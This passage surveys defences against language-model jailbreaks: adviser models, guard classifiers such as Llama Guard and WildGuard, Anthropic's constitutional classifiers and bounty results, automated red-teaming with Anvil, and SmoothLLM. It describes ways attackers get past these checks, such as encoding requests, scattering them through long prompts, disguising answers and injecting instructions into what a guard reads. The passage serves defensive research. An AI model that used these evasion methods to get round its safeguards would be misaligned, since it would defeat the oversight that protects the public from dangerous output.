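2. Bergeron adds any critique to the prompt and presents it as coming from the target's own "conscience". If there is no critique, the prompt stays as it was.
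3. The target answers.
4. The second model reads the answer and writes another critique if the answer seems unsafe.
5. The target uses that critique to rewrite its answer. If there is no critique, the user gets the original answer.

In the prescription example, the critique might be that the story disguises a request for working forgery instructions. Pisano and colleagues expect this to help because models often write a warning before dangerous material, and are less likely to write something harmful after a warning. A successful jailbreak makes the target skip the warning, and Bergeron puts one back. The researchers could not easily measure how likely a warning is, so this explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

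Most guards block what they flag, but Bergeron's second model only advises the target, which decides how to respond. This makes false alarms less harmful. When GPT-4 played both roles, it flagged 13% of a set of ordinary exam questions as attacks, yet it still gave a clear answer to nearly all of them. But the advice only helps if the target follows it. With the open model Mistral in both roles, the second model flagged 79% of attacks, but 29.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

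Xu and colleagues rated Bergeron the most effective defence they tested and put it in the "additional helper" family. Many of its published results, however, come from setups that use the same model to answer prompts and to advise on them. If defences are classified by whether the judging model shares its parameters with the model it protects, as suggested earlier, those setups are self-processing. Bergeron counts as auxiliary-model verification when the adviser is a different model, as when Pisano and colleagues had Mistral or Llama 2 advise GPT-3.5.

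### Guard models trained to label text

A guard model has a narrower job than Bergeron's adviser, since it only reads text and labels it. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for open guards. It is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset. The opening prompts came from an existing collection of conversations, and another Llama model wrote a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. Meta's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own models, then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to one of six categories. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and answers, three quarters of which were used for training. Some categories had very few examples, including illegal weapons, with 166 prompts, and self-harm, with 89.

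Llama Guard takes a conversation, a list of forbidden categories, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that an example violated and relabelled the example "safe". They did this to teach Llama Guard to apply whatever list it was given, so that an operator could later change the list without retraining.

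Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers on its own test data, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled under a different policy. That was still better than the two commercial moderation services in the comparison, but the drop shows how much a guard's score depends on whether the test uses the same definition of harm as the guard.

Llama Guard's data did not focus on jailbreaks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) aims to fill that gap with 86,759 training items, which apply jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations to both harmful and harmless requests. A guard trained only on harmful jailbreaks might learn to flag any role-play or odd instruction. With both kinds of example, it has to base its label on what the person is asking for. WildGuard also adds a third label for whether the answer is a refusal, which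 helps an operator find harmless requests that the target model wrongly refused.

The table gives scores on the human-labelled WildGuard test set. F1 combines the share of harmful items the guard catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak-style prompts | Answers to ordinary prompts | Answers to jailbreak-style prompts |
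|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4, with instructions | 93.4 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 68.4 |

Every model did worse on the jailbreak-style material, and the two Llama Guards' scores on the prompts fell by about half. Much of WildGuard's advantage on these prompts came from the synthetic jailbreak-style examples in its training data. When Rao and colleagues left those examples out, its score on the prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1.

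The WildGuard paper also tested the guards as filters around Tulu 2, an open chat model. Without a filter, 79.8% of harmful jailbreak prompts succeeded. Llama Guard 2 reduced this to 53.1% and WildGuard to 2.4%. The last figure probably overstates how well WildGuard works, because the same method of combining tactics produced both the test prompts and part of WildGuard's training data.

Results for Llama Guard 3 vary widely between tests. When *Logit-Gap Steering* used it to check answers from 13 models, the success rates of three attacks fell from 54–77% to 6–18%. In the test by Shang and Wei described earlier, it caught only 59% of the jailbroken answers, though 96% of the answers it flagged were jailbroken. The catch rate on one set of attacks therefore does not reliably predict the rate on another. More recent guards include GuardReasoner, from 2025, which Luo and Han describe as a reasoning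 model for checking prompts and answers together. Developers of commercial frontier models also run their own classifiers.

### Whether to check the prompt, the answer or both

Checking the prompt is the only option that can stop the target from running at all, but the guard has to see through the disguise. Answers add information. Pisano and colleagues found that checking them caught an extra 25% of their attacks. It doesn't follow that answers are always easier to judge. In the table above, GPT-4 and WildGuard scored lower on answers than on prompts, and the people who labelled the test set agreed with each other slightly less often about answers. (The comparison is rough, because F1 also depends on how many of the items are harmful.)

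A guard that reads the prompt and answer together can catch text that is harmful only in context, which self-examination can miss. But the guard also reads the attacker's words, which may include text meant to mislead it.

Running separate guards on the prompt and the answer, and blocking when either flags a problem, will catch more attacks than either guard alone. The pair will also block more harmless requests, up to 0.2% if each guard wrongly blocks 0.1%.

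### Whether to check while the answer streams

Many chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the guard checks only the finished answer, the user has to wait for all of it. Checking at intervals lets the user see text sooner, but they may read something harmful before the guard flags it. Partial answers are also harder to judge, because a forgery guide might open with a list of printing supplies.

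Frequent checks can raise the false alarm rate as well. Suppose that a service checks a 1,000-token answer every 50 tokens, and that each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer. If the 20 checks made independent mistakes, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%$$

Successive checks of an answer read mostly the same text, so their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the false alarm rate per answer should be lower than if the checks were independent. Operators still need to measure the rate per answer, because the rate per check could be misleading. One compromise is to hold back the latest few sentences until the guard has read them. This causes a short delay but makes a harmful passage less likely to appear on screen.

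### How large the guard should be

The guard runs on every request, so its size affects the total computation. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 partly for this reason. A 7-billion-parameter guard that runs twice per request, once on the prompt and once on the answer, adds about 8% to the computation of a target with 175 billion parameters. The same guard would triple the computation of a 7-billion-parameter target, if all the texts were of similar length.

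Training seems to matter more than size, at least among the models in these studies. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters and did better than GPT-4 on jailbreak-style prompts. Rao and colleagues built it on several base models and found only small differences, which they took as a sign that the training data was more important.

Pisano and colleagues compared advisers on 96 attacks and on 96 harmless prompts that used the same techniques, such as an elaborate role-play about planning a birthday party. Mistral and Llama 2 both had about 7 billion parameters, but Mistral caught 79% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the harmless prompts, while Llama 2 caught 97% and flagged 85%. Testing only on attacks would have favoured Llama 2, even though it was almost useless as a filter because it flagged nearly everything.

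### Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

Most guards produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system acts. With Llama Guard, the score is the probability that the first word of the verdict is "unsafe". A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Aegis-Guard, an open guard unrelated to the Aegis product mentioned earlier, comes in two versions that show the size of this trade-off. In the Tulu 2 tests, the "defensive" version let 12.4% of attacks succeed, and the system refused 16% of harmless prompts. With the "permissive" version, the figures were 32.7% and 3.6%.

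Which setting is better depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day and that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its guard catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be an excellent result in any of the tests above. There are 100 harmful requests, and the guard catches 95. There are also 9,999,900 harmless requests, and it flags about 10,000 of them. The share of flags that are correct is

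$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the service blocks everything the guard flags, more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for even half of the flags to be correct.

Published figures can hide this problem because harmful material makes up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In the Shang and Wei test, 96% of Llama Guard 3's alarms were correct, but 945 of the 2,000 answers were jailbroken. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe answers. At the same error rates, on traffic where 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, only about 3 in every 10,000 alarms would be correct. Ordinary traffic may well be easier to judge than that sample, but the false alarm rate would have to be more than 3,000 times lower for even half of the alarms to be correct.

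Test sets are also too small to measure the rates that matter here. With WildGuard as the filter, Tulu 2 refused one of 250 harmless prompts, or 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.2%. To measure the example's rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value, an operator would need around 100,000 harmless requests, preferably from the service's own users.

Given these numbers, the guard's flag is probably best used as a reason to check the request again. Only about 1 request in 1,000 gets flagged, so the service can afford a much more expensive second check on those. Suppose the second check also flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

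| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the fast guard | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 90 | about 100 |

Now nearly half of the blocks are correct, but the service misses about five more attacks. It could catch some of those by lowering the first threshold. If the fast guard caught 99% of attacks with 1% false alarms, the two checks together would catch about 94 attacks, but they would also block about 1,000 harmless requests unless the second check improved too.

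The 1% in this example is optimistic because it applies to harmless requests that the first guard has already wrongly flagged, and these are harder than average to classify. A second guard with similar training would probably repeat many of the first guard's mistakes, so it helps if the second check uses different information. It could read the target's answer as well as the prompt, or reason at length before deciding. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* suggests an early version of this idea, in which high-perplexity prompts are sent to another defence. The system could also respond to a flag with advice, as Bergeron does, so that a harmless user would still get an answer.

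A user's history can serve as a further check, because an attacker who needs many attempts will set off the guard far more often than most harmless users. But some harmless users will also set it off repeatedly, such as a nurse who often asks about overdoses, so repeated flags are better grounds for a careful review than for an automatic ban.

### What guards miss

Wei and colleagues' warning about filters that can't read an encoding also applies to languages. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard only on English and don't guarantee its performance in other languages.

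A guard can sometimes detect that text is encoded without being able to decode it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a check that takes little compute and is based on how language models split text into tokens. Strings that are common in the training data get their own tokens, so ordinary words need few tokens. Encoded text contains few common strings, so it breaks into many short tokens. The check flags prompts with unusually few characters per token and works without knowing which encoding was used.

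Like a perplexity filter, this check responds to the form of the text. Language models can do the same. In the Pisano tests, GPT-3.5 as the adviser caught every attack that used translation or a strange string, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless prompts with translated text and all of the harmless ones with strange strings. A high catch rate on unusual-looking attacks may therefore mean only that the guard flags unusual text, which is a problem for users who write in less common languages.

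Indirect requests are also difficult because the text looks normal and the guard has to infer the harm. In the same tests, GPT-4 caught 95% of the attacks overall but only two of the five that relied on reverse psychology. Guards can miss harm that their policy doesn't cover, too. OpenAI's moderation model, which screens for categories such as hate, harassment and violence, caught only 23% of the jailbroken answers that Shang and Wei had labelled.

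Some of a guard model's gaps come from its training labels. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to label the real-world prompts, only about 2% of their training data, even though the service did very badly in their own tests. GPT-4 had a much larger role because it checked the labels on the synthetic examples. It agreed with human labellers on 92% of prompts but only 82% of answers, so a guard that learned these labels perfectly would still disagree with people fairly often.

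An attacker can target the guard as well as the model behind it. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard, being a language model, may be open to prompt injection, in which the text it is checking contains instructions that change its verdict. Anyone can also download an open guard and practise attacks on it in private. Keeping the guard secret makes this harder, but *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports that researchers have broken detectors for manipulated images even when the detector's weights were secret. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that a strong detector should be as hard to find as a robust model. If that holds for text, adding a guard moves part of the problem to a model that is easier to retrain and has a simpler task, but that model needs defending too.

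## Running classifiers on a public frontier model

Most of the guard models described so far are research models that their makers tested on fixed sets of prompts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has put guards around public models, paid people to break the guards, and published many of the results. These guards cover only a few subjects. The first ones block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic has since added guards against cyberattacks.

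Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in the field and so give an attacker as much help as a model with no safeguards. A non-expert making such a weapon would need detailed, reliable help with most of the many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is of limited use.

### From a written policy to a classifier

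Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built its first system.

1. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are allowed and not allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes prompts for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
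3. The developers vary this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The same unrestricted model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, which also go into the training data.
5. The developers fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text. One model reads prompts and the other reads answers.

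The list of allowed content keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry, much as WildGuard's harmless jailbreak-style prompts keep it from flagging every role-play. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for examples from real users.

The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt, so it could miss an answer written in a code that the prompt set up. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

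The output classifier also has to work while the answer streams. It gives a score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes a threshold. The training labels, however, apply to whole answers. If s_t is the classifier's estimate after token t that the full answer will be harmful, training compares the label with

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

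at every token. The second term is the highest estimate so far. It matches how the system works in use, because one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't bring it back. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. The weight ω therefore starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### Paying people to break it

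Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten CBRN questions from a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jailbreak earned up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

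A model graded each answer by counting the details it shared with answers from an unrestricted model. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted ones. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all of their reports.

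Sharma and colleagues think that even these results overstate the leaks. Many of the best reports had reworded the questions until they looked innocent, or had drawn out very long answers that scored points through their length. Zaremba and colleagues also had difficulty with reworded requests, which make both successes and failures harder to interpret. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An operator therefore needs to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

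The prototype's much larger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The figures people usually quote for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and aimed at chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Participants in the bounty never attacked this later version. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when its constitution covered all the CBRN subjects.

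The paper also estimates what partial success would be worth to an attacker. It takes the best participant's six questions out of ten as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at all N of them is

$$0.6^N$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative. Independence is its weakest assumption, because a universal jailbreak that works on one question will probably work on the next.

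In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the method, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

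The participants had an advantage over a real attacker, because they could learn from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have repaired them. Even so, the demonstration showed that the first generation of classifiers could be broken.

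### Reading the answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first system that were found in further testing. Some attacks scattered the harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the target model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which hadn't read the prompt. Both exploit the fact that one classifier reads only the prompt and the other only the answer.

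These attacks also made the target less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally gets 74% of the questions right on a test of graduate-level science. Under one such attack it got 49%, and under another 32%. An attacker who has to use a disguise like this may receive worse advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less than either of these.

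Anthropic's first change was to use a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in light of it as the model writes. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the classifier cost 50% more to run.

The second change was a cascade, like the two-stage check worked through earlier. A small classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

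Finally, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the target computes anyway while it writes. If a_t stands for those activations at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

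A probe trained in the obvious way would do badly on streamed answers. Suppose that two answers share an opening and only one goes on to become harmful. The labels would push the probe towards calling the shared opening 50% harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the raw score over 16 tokens, to give z_t, and then weighting each token's share of the training loss by

$$\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

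A token that the probe scores as harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can score an innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag is enough to cut the answer off.

The savings follow from simple arithmetic. Take the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic as 1. The small classifier costs about a third of that, so the two-stage system costs

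$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the final system costs about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

The final system combines the two scores for escalated exchanges, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination caught more attacks than either part did alone. The probe's errors overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' errors did with each other, which makes the probe useful as a second check. The system no longer belongs wholly to the second-model family, because the probe depends on the target's internals.

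| System | Compute cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

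A serious vulnerability here means an attack that answered more than five of eight questions at half the unrestricted model's level of detail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the final system's refusal rate is only about a third lower, and the two versions in between refused less than the final one.

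The cost savings are large and well supported. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

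Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either the two-stage cascade or the final system, which testers attacked for about 1,700 hours. According to a footnote in the paper, however, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results show only what its participants could do for the money on offer, and stronger attackers exist.

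### What Anthropic claimed in May 2025

Anthropic first put these classifiers into regular service in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model's protections depend on its capabilities, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

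Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards significantly obstruct the most likely routes to harm, above all the use of a publicly known universal jailbreak. Anthropic does not rule out such jailbreaks, but expects effective ones to be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten.

That estimate depends on how quickly Anthropic can repair the classifiers. To test this, Anthropic used a language model to generate variations on known jailbreaks and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks that red-teamers made later fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, although deploying one could take days. With the new classifier, false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

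Other measures support the classifiers. Slower and more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a standing bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Customers with a legitimate need can get access without the classifiers if they apply and pass a manual check.

The report gives two reasons why a successful jailbreak might not help an attacker much. First, the four people who answered every question in the public demonstration needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33. Second, across the eight questions, answers that passed contained about 70% as many of the expected details as the unrestricted model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the 70% figure may understate how much detail a jailbreak can extract. On one question, the jailbroken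 answers scored higher than the unrestricted ones.

Much also depends on the assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If jailbreaks are available one day in ten, an attacker with a two-month project could expect about six usable days and save up questions for them. The report acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, and that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely than an attacker needing sustained advice.

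It also warns that its large human tests used earlier classifiers. The deployed ones were smaller and set to refuse less, so they might be easier to break. They blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from the bounty, compared with 93.1% for the earlier classifiers, but a fixed collection can't show how people would adapt to the deployed system.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal, prevent misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, or withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. Extracting one such fact from Claude therefore doesn't show that the safeguards fail at their stated purpose. But these limits also mean that the evidence for the safeguards has little bearing on the forged prescription, or on most of what people call jailbreaking.

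### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 was about how much a narrow jailbreak should count. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

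Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as ITPro reported in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It later ran the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including two from other companies, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available.

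The government still had reasons for caution. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and the safeguards are what separate Fable 5 from it. When someone bypasses them, officials can't immediately know whether the bypass allows just routine bug-finding or everything the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work, but its list of restricted activities, published after the model's return, includes writing exploits.

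WIRED reported a White House demand that the guardrails be impossible to bypass, which security experts called infeasible. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A developer also could not prove that it had met the White House's standard. Red-teaming can show how long testers took to find a bypass, or that they found none in a certain number of hours, but neither result rules out a future bypass.

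According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations on 26 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

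Fable 5 already had a wider "safety margin" than any earlier Claude model, meaning that its classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak might then unlock only harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones. The new classifier further inconvenienced ordinary users by flagging even more harmless coding and debugging. After the return, Anthropic set out how the classifiers should treat four kinds of work.

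| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
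| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

A classifier alone can't decide which requests in the middle categories to allow. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, and the text doesn't show whether the system's owner has given permission. Better checks on who the user is could reduce false refusals in cases where a better classifier could not.

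Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
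- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can learn of it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0.

A shared scale would have given both sides something more precise to argue about in June. Its first criterion compares what a jailbroken model can do with what other available tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw discovered in 2021. This would have been severe in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The comparison makes sense for deciding what to repair first. Awkwardly, it also means that a jailbreak's rating falls as rival models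 become more dangerous, and some of the companies drafting the scale develop those rivals.

### Evidence from other organisations

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own products, though Cunningham and colleagues thank CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the classifiers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave the two government bodies prototypes before release, along with versions of its models with different levels of protection. It reports that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. This supports using outside testers, but the evidence is Anthropic's own account of their work.

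OpenAI has adopted a similar structure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first classifier detects whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and only those conversations go to a check that uses more computation. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Detecting a topic is easier because it doesn't require judging intent, but a topic filter probably sends more harmless science to the second stage and could miss a request that hides its subject. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

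Two developers have chosen a two-stage design, which is some evidence that the design is practical but doesn't show how hard either system is to break. Google's tests on Gemini, mentioned earlier, don't show this either, because they concern prompt injection.

### Automated attacks on deployed classifiers

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many significant jailbreaks as all of its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The comparison used bounties run from 20 April to 11 September on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers.

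The method, a system called Anvil, runs many Claude sessions in parallel and lets each adapt its approach to the target's replies. Anthropic published the details on 13 November, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised them in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biology questions | In one bounty, 430 hours over more than seven weeks gave a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 pairings of a question with a classifier version, and a tie in the other |
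| 24 pairings of a cybersecurity task with a model | Tried 22 and reported success in 11, but 9 of these relied on less protected models | Succeeded in all 24, with the first success after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

Within 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found jailbreaks that elicited significant harmful information on the biology questions. It also produced three candidate universal jailbreaks, which did better on average than the human testers' two best.

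Anvil's results suggest that 1,700 hours of human effort failed to produce a universal jailbreak partly because human patience is limited, so such jailbreaks may be less rare than that failure implied. A developer that relies only on a bounty may therefore overestimate its defences, especially as Anvil's success rate generally rose when it used a stronger Claude model.

Outsiders can't simply copy the method. Anthropic ran the attacking model without its usual safeguards, which, when switched on, blocked 97% of the attacking sessions, and 85% at the first request. The system that Anvil replaced had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through. But someone with a capable open model wouldn't face the safeguards, and not having the scores may only slow them down.

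The classifiers still increased the number of messages an attack needed. Most of the cybersecurity tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, and most took between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. This gives an operator more time to notice that an account is repeatedly flagged, but it doesn't help if nobody is watching or if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

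Anthropic has also used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect a model's hidden reasoning. On a fixed set of attacks, successive versions cut the share that got through from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly 80-fold improvement. The gain was much smaller when Anvil could adapt to each version. The number of requests it needed before half of its sessions succeeded rose about threefold, from 2,631 to 9,003 on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. In live traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not credit Anvil with all of the decline, because it made other changes over the same period.

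## Altering the prompt and taking a vote

The classifiers in the last two sections have to recognise harmful text. Input permutation instead damages the prompt slightly, in the hope that the jailbreak stops working while an ordinary request still makes sense. The target model can then refuse the harmful request because of its own safety training. The method comes from randomised smoothing in image recognition, where a defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Researchers like it partly because it sometimes allows a certificate, a proved lower bound on how often the defence succeeds. Each certificate holds only under stated conditions, which much of this section describes.

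### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM only sends prompts to the target model and reads its answers, so it also works with closed models. Robey and colleagues give it three settings: the number of copies N, the share q of characters to change in each copy, and a voting threshold, normally one half.

1. The system makes N copies of the whole prompt.
2. It randomly changes a share q of the characters in each copy. A "swap" replaces characters at scattered positions, a "patch" replaces a consecutive run of them, and an "insert" adds new characters after randomly chosen ones.
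3. The target answers each copy separately.
4. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. The system takes a vote. The jailbreak side wins only with more than half of the answers, so a tie goes to the defence.
6. The user gets a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

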